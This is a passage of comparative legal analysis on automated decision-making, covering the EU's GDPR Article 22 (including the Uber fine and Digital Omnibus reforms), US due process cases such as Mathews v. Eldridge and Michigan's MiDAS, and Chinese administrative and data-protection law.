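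The re-examination must come before the measure, and a passenger cannot waive it by consenting. The Court's reasons concern error and the ability to go to court, and have little to do with the worth of being judged by a person. The five-in-six figure is a strong instrumental reason for human review, but it would weaken if the systems improved. The objection to opaque criteria would last longer, since even an accurate system could leave a passenger unable to find out what she had to answer. In these cases, at least, the European judges' reasoning would be familiar to an American lawyer trained on *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

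### The Uber drivers

The rule was rarely associated with large penalties until 21 August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced a fine of €824,990,000 against the ride-hailing company Uber. The only larger fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023, concerned transfers of data to the United States.

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. There were 171 drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, through which the national authorities cooperate. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. It had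 already fined Uber twice over the same complaint, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The first fine was €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and the second was €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

The third decision concerned how Uber drivers lost access to the app between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* describes. If it detected signs of fraud, such as needless detours that raised the fare, it suspended the account. Low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent removal. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority found that there was no human intervention, that Uber had violated the prohibition in Article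 22, and that it had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

The facts left little room for argument over "solely" or "significantly". Nobody had weighed the cases, and the drivers lost income.

Uber called the €825 million fine disproportionate. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber's defence that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that it no longer removes anyone permanently through automated systems alone. The regulator accepts that the violations have ended, so this defence bears more on the size of the fine than on what happened before 2023. Uber also pointed out that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (The Next Web, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*). That figure covers one year and one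 ground for losing an account, and leaves out the suspensions for suspected fraud that started the case. The authority has not published a total. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

Uber might have tried the contract exception, since it has contracts with its drivers and a platform can hardly perform them without removing people who cheat. But the exception covers only automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. Under the Working Party's guidelines, automation is unnecessary if effective and less intrusive means are available, and Uber's present use of human reviewers suggests that they were. The guidelines accept that a firm with tens of thousands of applicants for one job may need software to sift them. Whether a human could have done the work is therefore an important question under the present law, but the European Commission has proposed making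 it irrelevant.

### Britain leaves the rule and Brussels reopens it

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation in the UK may now make significant decisions by software alone without fitting them into one of the three exceptions. It has to tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions largely survive for sensitive data. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

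An English housing office could therefore refuse the warehouse worker automatically, as long as it then listened to her explanation about the overtime. If her claim depended on a disability, the software would be using health data, so the stricter rules would apply. In other cases, British law no longer requires a human to make the initial decision, but it still requires one to respond afterwards. The loss may be small for someone who knows her rights and has the time to use them.

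In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a less drastic change in the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU data rules. Its version of Article 22 replaced the "right not to be subject" with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the same three grounds applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, saw a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and feared that automation could become the default in jobs, credit and services. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, likewise objected that the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban.

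On its own, the new opening changes less than these critics suggest. The words "only where" still exclude solely automated decisions outside the three grounds, and removing the word "right" would end any argument that the rule applies only when a person invokes it. The rewording might still have some effect. Courts tend to read exceptions to a protective rule narrowly, and they would have less reason to do so if the three grounds became ordinary conditions for permitting these decisions.

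The more important change is a clause on contracts. It would let software make a decision necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A lender must decide whether to lend before it signs a loan agreement, so the exception would cover nearly every automated credit decision, even if a person could easily have made it. Uber's current use of human reviewers would no longer count against it. Drivers would keep the right to human intervention and the right to contest a suspension, and people dealing with companies would be in much the same position as people in Britain are now. The clause would not help the housing office, which would still need a statute.

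### Where the Council and Parliament stand

The Commission can only propose a text, which the European Parliament and the Council, representing the member states' governments, must then agree on. The governments resisted at first. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed their first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22.

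The Council of the EU's draft mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject" but left most of the substance of the Commission's change in place. The accompanying recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, kept the Commission's point that, for contracts, an organisation could leave a decision to software even if a human could also take it. The recital also kept the Commission's advice that, among equally effective automated solutions, the organisation should use the less intrusive one. That advice does not call for comparing automated solutions with a decision made by a person.

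A recital guides interpretation but cannot override an article, so judges and regulators would have to decide how much weight to give it. Barczentewicz (2026), who favours reform, argues in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council's general approach trims the statute, "fattens the recitals" and hands power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. The criticism is fair for Article 22, because regulators have read "necessary" strictly since 2017 and a recital would give them more room to continue than a clause in the article itself would.

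The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October 2026 and adopted a mandate two weeks later. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes late changes concerning trade secrets and the burden on small companies, so the June compromise on Article 22 probably survived. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany's objections included the lack of a prior impact assessment and the rules on cookies, which suggests that automated decisions were not the governments' main disagreement.

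Most people discover an automated decision by asking an organisation for their data, so another part of the June draft could matter as much to people like the Uber drivers. It would let an organisation refuse a request from someone who abuses the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The recitals give examples of people who ask only to extract money or cause damage. A driver seeking evidence for a dispute about his work is doing neither, but a company might argue that his request concerns employment rather than data protection. Turki (2026) reports in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data rights.

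Parliament has no position yet. Its members have tabled more than a thousand amendments to the package, and Rudl expects a common position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council cannot begin before then, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 deadline its heads of government set in March. Until the two institutions agree, Article 22 remains in force as a prohibition, which is how the Court of Justice interpreted it in 2023.

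## The American argument from procedural due process

The United States has no general rule like Article 22. An American who objects to a decision by a government computer usually has to argue that the procedure around it was unfair under the Constitution's two due process clauses. The Fifth Amendment's clause binds the federal government, and the Fourteenth's binds the states. Neither specifies who or what must make the decision. A public office may therefore use a machine as long as its procedure is fair, and American judges have spent fifty years working out which procedural protections are worth their cost to the government.

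### What the Constitution protects

A judge considers whether a procedure was fair only if the government has taken someone's life, liberty or property. Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has held that a public benefit or a public job can count as a person's property if a statute or a contract entitles her to it, but not if she only hopes to get it. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case about software that rated teachers, a federal court found that teachers had property in their jobs if the school district could dismiss them only for good cause, while those on fixed-term contracts had it only until the term ended.

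If officials may grant or refuse a benefit as they please, nobody is entitled to it, so an applicant has no property for the Constitution to protect. German law lets software decide alone only where officials have no discretion, which is where American due process is strongest.

Once a person has shown that the government took something the Constitution protects, the court decides how much process she was due, which depends on the circumstances. Most of the law comes from two cases about people who lost their benefits.

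### A hearing before the money stops

In the late 1960s, twenty New Yorkers on welfare sued because officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without a hearing. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. After the suits began, the city introduced a procedure under which a caseworker with doubts about a recipient had to discuss them with her, and a supervisor then wrote to her giving the reasons for ending her payments. She had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and she could send that official a written statement but could not meet him. If she lost, her payments stopped at once, and she could have a full hearing with witnesses only afterwards.

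In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their benefits. A recipient has nothing else to live on while she waits for the result, unlike a dismissed official or a contractor who loses government work. The Court also held that she must be able to speak to the person who decides, question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer. Written submissions were not enough, because many recipients could not write well, and a recipient cannot adjust a letter to address the official's concerns as they come up. The city also could not rely on the caseworker to present her side, since he had usually gathered the evidence against her.

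All these objections to letters also apply to web forms. The warehouse worker's form was worse than New York's procedure because it had no room for a statement.

Justice Brennan, who wrote the opinion, appealed to the nation's commitment to "the dignity and well-being of all persons within its borders" to explain why the state itself has an interest in paying welfare without interruption. His reason for the hearing was instrumental rather than based on dignity. He gave it "one function only", which was to protect people from losing their benefits by mistake.

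Justice Black dissented. He objected that the government would have to keep paying people, including frauds, until their hearings ended, and would seldom get the money back. He also objected that the majority had simply weighed one interest against another, and that nothing showed "what tomorrow's balance will be". This second objection was fair, and the Court did not answer it for six years.

### Eldridge and the three factors

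George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a bad back. In 1972 he reported on a questionnaire that he was no better. After consulting his doctor and a psychiatrist, the state agency wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He replied that the agency already had enough. When it stopped his payments, he went straight to a federal court, relying on *Goldberg*.

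Eldridge lost. Powell (1976) wrote for the majority in *Mathews v. Eldridge* that courts should consider three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away (and the probable value of any extra safeguard), and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. Powell thought Eldridge's interest was weaker than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits do not depend on need and the agency would repay Eldridge if he eventually won. The risk of error seemed low, since most cases turned on medical reports, which doctors can write clearly. Hearings for everyone would be expensive and might leave less money for other claimants.

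Brennan, now dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to creditors, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6 per cent, and the government cited 3.3 per cent. The higher figure covered only people who had lost on reconsideration and appealed again. The lower one covered everybody but left out mistakes that the agency had corrected on reconsideration; including those would have raised it to 12.2 per cent. None of the figures included people who wrongly lost their benefits and never complained. Powell thought that "bare statistics" were rarely a good measure of fairness. The same caution applies when a software company reports that its product is 97 per cent accurate.

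### The balance as arithmetic

Powell did not write a formula, but his three factors fit into one easily. A safeguard is due if:

(error rate without it − error rate with it) × harm from one wrongful decision > cost of the safeguard per case

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency ends 10,000 people's benefits each year, that each benefit is worth $3,000, and that having a person check the software's decision costs $60 per case. Checking every case would cost $600,000.

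| Software and stakes | Wrongful terminations without the check | With the check | Harm avoided | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude software, $3,000 at stake | 800 (8%) | 300 (3%) | $1,500,000 | $600,000 |
| Better model, $3,000 at stake | 100 (1%) | 80 (0.8%) | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Better model, $40,000 at stake | 100 (1%) | 80 (0.8%) | $800,000 | $600,000 |

The check is clearly worth having with crude software, but with the better model it costs ten times what it saves. Each check costs $60, which is two per cent of the $3,000 lost in a wrongful termination, so it pays only if it prevents at least two wrongful terminations in every hundred cases. If the software makes fewer than two mistakes in a hundred, even a reviewer who caught all of them would cost too much.

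A machine may therefore decide more on its own as it becomes more accurate, and it has to be more accurate where people have more to lose. The American approach appeals strongly to anyone who expects AI to keep improving, because nobody has to settle in advance which decisions must be left to humans, and an agency that wants to remove its human reviewers knows what evidence it needs.

The human check is also the first safeguard an agency would drop, because it is the most expensive. Suppose that showing people how the software calculated their income costs $1 each and lowers the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. This saves $3 per person, so the agency should do it even with the better model. That one-line explanation would probably help the warehouse worker more than an official who clicks "confirm".

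The arithmetic leaves some things out. Powell wrote that financial cost alone does not control the result. The harm is also hard to price. The $3,000 figure is too high for someone with savings who later gets the money back, and far too low for a family that loses its home in the meantime. In the second row of the table, the agency knowingly lets twenty people a year lose their benefits because preventing those losses would cost too much. Powell accepted this, writing that due process rules are shaped by the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Those twenty people make it hard to dismiss Mashaw's objection that the test neglects questions of value.

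### Formulas that nobody could check

The calculation requires an error rate. In the best-known American cases about algorithms, the people affected could not find out what it was, and the agencies had made little effort to do so.

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget to help them live at home rather than in an institution. The money comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. An assessor visits each person, fills in a form of about six pages and types the answers into a program, which starts with a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. One woman's budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and produced the notice of the result. The assessor described her needs, but no human evaluated the resulting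 budget. Some budgets fell by as much as 42 per cent, according to the *Class Action Complaint* that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho filed for the people affected. When they asked why, the state's health department replied that its formula was a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho's page about *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

A federal court made the department disclose the formula. In 2016 Winmill described in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* how the department had built it. The department began with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733. Many of the others had missing data, identity numbers that matched nobody, or absurd entries, including a budget of $24 million. The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little. They knew that it needed recalibrating every year but had not recalibrated it. When officials still reconsidered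 contested budgets by hand, they raised 62 per cent of them.

The department answered that the sample was still statistically significant and that the average person did not spend her whole budget. Winmill was unpersuaded, because hundreds of people had budgets that were too small even if the average budget was sufficient.

The program made so many mistakes that people needed a good appeal process, but the process was poor. A person could get more money only if her "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined the phrase, and officials gave no reasons when they refused. Almost 39 per cent of the people in the programme had no legal guardian, and the state did not pay for anyone to help them appeal. The department kept the assessor's scoring booklet out of hearings because a publisher held the copyright. Winmill weighed the publisher's possible losses against the risk of error and found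 that a court order limiting who saw the booklet would protect the publisher well enough.

He held that the system "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" (quoted in the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*). He ordered the department to write down its standards, give reasons, let people use the booklet and find a competent helper for each person before it confirmed a cut. A European lawyer might notice that he did not require a human to set the budgets. The remedy has been slow. The parties settled in 2016, the court appointed a special master (an outside expert who supervises compliance) in 2024, and according to the ACLU of Idaho, the state still had no fair system by November 2025.

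From 2011, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with its own software and kept the method secret even from the district. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers whom the scores marked as ineffective. It told teachers that it would not correct an individual wrong score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. Even an expert working for the teachers, who had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, could not reproduce the scores.

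In May 2017 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' procedural claim to proceed. The judge relied on an older case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over a drug test after the laboratory destroyed their samples. An appeals court had held that the controllers had a right to test the samples themselves, and the judge thought teachers likewise had a right to check their scores. SAS could keep its method secret, but the district could not then use it to dismiss teachers.

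The two sides settled that October, before trial (Education Week, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The teachers had also argued that the scores measured teaching badly because they were volatile and biased against some kinds of classroom. They lost on this point because the Constitution only requires a government's methods to be rational, and the judge accepted that rational governments may use "blunt tools". In the procedural part of his ruling, "accuracy" meant only that the computer had used the right data and followed the vendor's method correctly. Due process therefore let a teacher check the calculation but gave her almost no way to challenge the theory behind it. The Court of Justice's suggestion in Dun & Bradstreet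 has much the same limit.

### How much weight a secret score may carry

A Wisconsin judge used a score that Eric Loomis could not examine when sentencing him, and the sentence stood. Loomis had pleaded guilty to driving a car without the owner's consent and trying to flee a traffic officer. Prosecutors believed that he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the court received a report with his results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a defendant with a group of similar people and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The report included an explicit warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence was or whether someone went to prison. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled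 out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge a COMPAS score whose method the company kept secret. An expert witness added that the sentencing judge did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote for the state's supreme court that using the score was constitutional because it had not been determinative. The sentencing judge had given independent reasons, and he later said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. The court required any future pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to include a written list of the tool's limitations. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reproduces that list.

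This is the least convincing of the American rulings. If a score changes the sentence, the defendant cannot examine what changed it, and if scores never affect sentences, judges have no reason to read them. The test also relies on a judge's own account of what influenced him, which is weak evidence because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

The Houston school district also argued that its scores were only one factor. The argument failed because the district's own documents set targets for removing teachers with low scores, and the judge thought it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would ignore them. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in SCHUFA when it asked whether lenders draw strongly on a credit score. In both the United States and the EU, then, a score's legal status depends on how people use it. Statistics showing that a bank refuses almost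 everyone with a low score are much better evidence of that use than a sentencing judge's recollection.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency laid off staff and replaced them with a $46 million fraud-detection system called MiDAS. This fairly crude, rule-based system treated any discrepancy in a person's data as evidence of fraud, and could then find that person guilty by default. Between 2013 and 2015 it falsely accused more than 40,000 people, according to *Technology and Public Law*, a study of automation in government. The agency seized their tax refunds and part of their wages, and charged penalties of four times the sum it said they owed, plus interest. Some 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy.

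The study gives MiDAS an error rate of 93 per cent, citing the state's auditor general. The law professor Frank Pasquale specifies in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) that this is the share of fraud charges that were wrong, not the share of all claims.

At that rate, a $60 check that caught every mistake would have been worth buying even if a false accusation had cost its victim only $65. The agency did not buy it, probably because of its incentives. It saved on salaries and collected more than $60 million in four years. A judge applying *Mathews* counts the victim's loss, but an agency deciding whether to automate pays for that loss only if somebody sues and wins.

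The first important settlement, in 2017, required the agency to stop using the automated functions without human review and to refund some of the money. Whether victims could also get damages took much longer to resolve. In July 2022, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan's supreme court held that people can seek damages from state agencies that violate their constitutional rights. The state settled for $20 million the following January, about eight years after the last of the false accusations. *Bauserman* matters beyond unemployment benefits because an agency that may have to pay for its errors has a reason to work out a system's error rate before using it.

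### Technological due process

Hearings deal with one person at a time, but a faulty line of code repeats the same mistake in thousands of cases. The law professor Danielle Citron's 2008 article "Technological Due Process" centres on this problem. As Pasquale summarises it, she warned that states were cutting corners by deciding claims with code that oversimplified the law. One of her examples was Colorado, where programmers had built more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

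Citron argued that such programmers change the law without meaning to. An American agency normally has to announce a new rule and invite comments before adopting it, but the public gets no chance to comment on a programmer's misreading. She wanted agencies to test their systems, publish the code and keep a record of the rules the software applied in each case. Officials who hear appeals would have to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. She also wanted people to make the decisions that call for discretion.

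Her proposals look even better under the *Mathews* calculation. Using the invented figures from before, suppose that a $200,000 audit of the better model finds a fault and cuts its error rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This spares fifty people a wrong decision each year, a benefit worth $150,000. The audit therefore pays for itself by the end of the second year, whereas checking every case by hand never does. A court that looks only at the claimant in front of it will miss this, because no single claim justifies a $200,000 audit.

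Pasquale wants more than audits. He argues that in all but trivial or routine cases, due process should include a chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a human being, an explanation of that judgment and an appeal. He acknowledges that no court of last resort had decided whether the hearing must be before a human. He thinks the requirement is implicit, since all the case law grew out of people confronting other people. That history is weak evidence, because judges who wrote before computers had no machine alternative to rule out.

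He has a better argument from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who hold that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to being judged themselves. A machine cannot go to prison or lose its benefits. They think a human should decide even if that makes decisions no more accurate, so their reason concerns dignity. The *Mathews* test has no obvious place for such a reason.

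### Who falls outside

Everything so far concerns people who already have something that the government takes away. A first-time applicant is in a weaker position, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether she has a property interest in a benefit she has not yet received. Several lower courts have held that she does if the statute entitles everyone who qualifies, and the class Winmill protected in Idaho included applicants. The warehouse worker was claiming for the first time, so an American version of her case would start with an argument about whether the Constitution applied at all. She would probably lose that argument if the housing programme had a fixed budget and a waiting list.

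Standing, the rule that federal courts hear only people with a concrete injury, excludes others. The rule is not always hard to meet. The Houston teachers could seek an order against the scores because they faced a realistic danger of losing their jobs, although a claim for damages might have required an actual loss. But software often produces a damaging label that nobody has acted on yet. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, after comparing only their first and last names. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to businesses could sue for damages over the false label, but that the other 6,332, who had the same label in their files, could not.

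Some people might also sell their protection. Pasquale imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they agree to let a learned model read their social media accounts and end their benefits without appeal. The state could not write such a term into the benefit itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) that a government cannot create an entitlement and reserve the power to end it without due process. It is less clear whether the state could get the same result through a separate agreement. American courts have let employers hold workers to similar waivers, and Pasquale fears that governments will copy them. Under Article 22, by contrast, consent does not remove the safeguards.

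The largest group that due process doesn't protect is people dealing with private companies. An American driver whose account Uber's software suspended would have no due process claim, however bad the software was. A public body stays responsible for software it buys, as the Houston school district found, but a company making its own decisions owes only what statutes and contracts require.

### California's statutory route

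California has given people rights against such companies through its privacy legislation. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, completed its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025 and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when a business uses software to replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. They don't cover every loan, because the privacy law exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy legislation, including the data in a typical mortgage application. The business must tell people beforehand and, if they ask, explain the logic of the system and how it used the output in their case. A human reviewer counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information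 and has the authority to change the decision, which is much the same as what European regulators ask for.

People can also opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules further relax the duty to offer an opt-out for some hiring decisions and for allocating work. A company with many customers will probably find appeals cheaper than opt-outs, so most Californians are likely to get a machine's decision first and be able to appeal to a person afterwards, as people in Britain now do.

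The rules do not bind public authorities. Due process and ordinary administrative law govern their use of software, and federal agencies are also subject to White House memoranda on AI. From January 2027, a Californian whom a large company dismisses by software can insist on an opt-out or a human appeal, however accurate the company's model is. If a public agency uses an equally accurate model to cut off her benefits, she has a stronger constitutional claim to a fair procedure, but *Mathews* may not entitle her to a human check before the money stops.

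## The Chinese argument from lawful and efficient administration

In parts of China, a computer can register a sole trader and issue the licence within seconds, without any official seeing the application. The system checks the proposed name against a list of banned names, looks up the address in an official database, offers a fixed menu of business activities and confirms the applicant's identity by face recognition. An American lawyer would ask how often the system makes mistakes, and a European lawyer would ask which exception to Article 22 it relies on. Chinese lawyers who defend such systems start from the administration's duties to carry out the law, treat like cases alike and not keep people waiting.

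### Why let the machine decide

Fu Chuangyu, a law professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, sets out this position in *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构* (2025), which asks when the law should permit fully automated administration. Fu begins with Article 3 of China's constitution, under which people's congresses create and supervise the administrative organs, so officials derive their power from the legislature. Critics object that a computer program breaks this connection. Fu replies that it survives if the organ set up the system, helped design it and made sure that its parameters follow the statute's conditions. The organ then issues the decision in its own name and answers for it to the legislature and the courts.

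Fu's second condition concerns how well the system does the job. China's Civil Servant Law requires officials to uphold the law, work diligently and act fairly. Fu thinks these duties exist so that the state performs its tasks lawfully, professionally, fairly and responsibly, and that a program which achieves this is as acceptable as an official. On this view, a person can complain that a decision is wrong or that the office treated her worse than her neighbour, but not simply that a machine made the decision. The European argument from recognition does allow that complaint.

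Fu extends the argument to decisions in which officials have discretion. Two drivers who commit the same offence may get different fines because one met a strict officer or the other knows someone at the station. Many Chinese agencies therefore publish discretion benchmarks, tables that list the penalty for each set of circumstances, and software can apply such a table to everyone. Opponents say that software will overlook whatever is unusual about a case. Fu answers that an official who follows the table overlooks the same things, so the fault lies in the table, and that anyone who objects can still ask for a person to review the decision.

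Fu also doubts that many decisions are free of judgement. A court in Jiangsu province held that a car runs a red light even if only part of it has crossed the stop line, because that part still gets in the way of people crossing. The court made a value judgement, which a camera can now apply.

It is hard to say how much favouritism automation removes, because Fu gives no figures. In a 2019 case in Shenzhen, the authority that distributes permits for new cars argued that it faced an enormous and constant stream of applications, and that less manual intervention kept the process clean and efficient. This is plausible, but the authority was defending its own system. The evidence on safety is better. *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (Cheng, Dong and Pang, 2025) found that accidents fell, and stayed lower, near intersections where a large Chinese city had installed cameras that use machine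 learning to spot violations. Because the cameras only detect violations, the study supports automatic detection more than automatic punishment.

Government policy favours more automation. In 2018 Xi Jinping called for AI systems that serve government decision-making, and in October 2025 two central agencies issued guidelines that list decision support among the uses of large language models in government. Many local governments have connected their systems to DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Fu tried DeepSeek on a real case from Gansu province, in which a small firm had piled up about 4,000 tonnes of coal in the open without controlling the dust and had then corrected the problem. The environmental bureau had fined the firm 48,000 yuan. DeepSeek proposed 65,000, which Fu considers a small gap, although the firm would have paid 35 per cent more.

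Fu does not want a learned model to decide on this basis alone, and would require a statute that sets out the purpose, conditions and method. Software that applies a published benchmark would need a lighter authorisation, which a ministry could give by interpreting existing law. Where officials have no discretion, the person's informed consent would usually be enough.

Most Chinese scholars are stricter, as Fu acknowledges. Li Qing (2023), in *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, would require new authorisation from the legislature for any system that takes over an official's power to impose burdens on people. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, accepts that automation makes regulation faster and more consistent and removes bias and emotion, but would bar it from all discretionary decisions and from administrative detention, in which the police lock someone up without a trial.

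### Dignity, equality and the student with the formulas

China's constitution supports applying one standard to everyone more directly than it supports any objection to decisions by machines. Article 33 makes all citizens equal before the law and, since a 2004 amendment, commits the state to respect and protect human rights. Article 27 requires state organs to be lean and efficient.

Article 38, on the "personal dignity" of citizens, has much less legal effect than Article 1 of Germany's Basic Law. It appears in the middle of the list of citizens' rights, and no Chinese court can strike down a statute for violating it, because the constitution leaves its own enforcement to the National People's Congress, the national legislature, and its Standing Committee. The Chinese phrase, *renge zunyan*, also has a different meaning. *Renge* refers to someone's character or standing, so the phrase is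 close to honour and reputation, as in the older European law that Whitman described, and a polite refusal by software would not violate dignity in this sense.

Dignity still appears in Chinese data law. The Personal Information Protection Law, in the bilingual text at China Justice Observer, treats information as sensitive if a leak could easily harm someone's personal dignity or endanger her safety or property. Zhang goes further in a Chinese law journal, evidently drawing on the German object formula, and warns that a state that knows everything about a person can reduce her to an object of discipline. Zhang adds that risk scores offend her dignity because they assume she cannot depart from her group's pattern.

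Chinese due process comes more from judges, and above all from the case of Tian Yong, a student at the University of Science and Technology Beijing. In 1996 an invigilator noticed that he had brought a sheet of formulas into an exam. The university decided to expel him but never formally told him. He went on attending classes and paying fees, and the university gave him a new student card. When his classmates graduated in 1998, it refused him a diploma because its records listed him as expelled. No statute required a university to hear students before expelling them, but a Beijing court ruled in 1999 that the university should have informed Tian directly and let him defend himself, and it ordered the university to issue the diploma.

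The Supreme People's Court published the ruling for other judges to consult and in 2014 made it a guiding case, which lower courts should take into account. Zhang reports that courts have since required notice in other fields where no statute clearly did, including the re-examination of patents and the registration of land rights. In 2004 the State Council, China's central government, listed due procedure among the basic requirements of lawful administration, along with efficiency and convenience for the public.

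Legislators later wrote much of this into statute. Under the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), an authority must tell a person what penalty it intends to impose and why, and must hear her defence. If it refuses to hear her, it may not impose the penalty, and it may not increase the penalty because she defended herself. NPC Observer's *Administrative Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China*, a guide to the statute, recommends an analysis by the American lawyer Jamie Horsley that presents the 2021 revision as strengthening due process. Zhang fears that automation will undo these gains, since a system that detects a violation and sets the penalty at the same instant leaves no time to hear a defence. Chinese scholars have adopted Citron's term "technological due process" for the safeguards they want.

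The same statute requires agencies to publish their discretion benchmarks. This helps a driver predict her fine, but the "one standard" often applies only within a province. Fu compares two provinces' benchmarks for exceeding the speed limit by more than half, an offence for which the police may revoke a driver's licence. Suppose a driver with no earlier violations goes 185 km/h on an expressway with a limit of 120. Hunan's benchmark allows the police to revoke her licence because she exceeded 180. The grounds that Fu quotes from Anhui would not cover her, because they require twice the limit or a second offence. If both provinces automated their benchmarks, each would treat its own drivers more equally, but the difference between the provinces would remain.

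### A right to refuse

China's closest equivalent to Article 22 of the GDPR is Article 24 of the National People's Congress's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). It requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results to be fair and impartial. If a decision may significantly affect someone's rights and interests, that person may ask for an explanation and may refuse to let the organisation decide "only through automated decision making".

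| | Article 24, China | Article 22, EU |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Programs that evaluate a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and then decide | Any solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Starting point | The organisation may decide by software until the person refuses | The organisation may not, unless a contract, a statute or explicit consent allows it |
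| Fair results | Article 24 requires them | Article 22 does not mention them |
| Next step for the person | No rule on who decides after a refusal, or how | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and contestation |

China's legislators thus chose roughly a right to object, a reading of Article 22 that the European Court of Justice rejected. Article 24 is stronger in one respect, because it lists no exceptions. A Chinese bank cannot answer a customer's refusal of an automated decision by saying that the contract made automation necessary.

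The statute defines automated decision-making more narrowly than European law does. A program that assesses income clearly evaluates a person's finances, but a speed camera that records a single offence hardly evaluates the driver's habits. The most common automated penalty in China may therefore fall outside the article.

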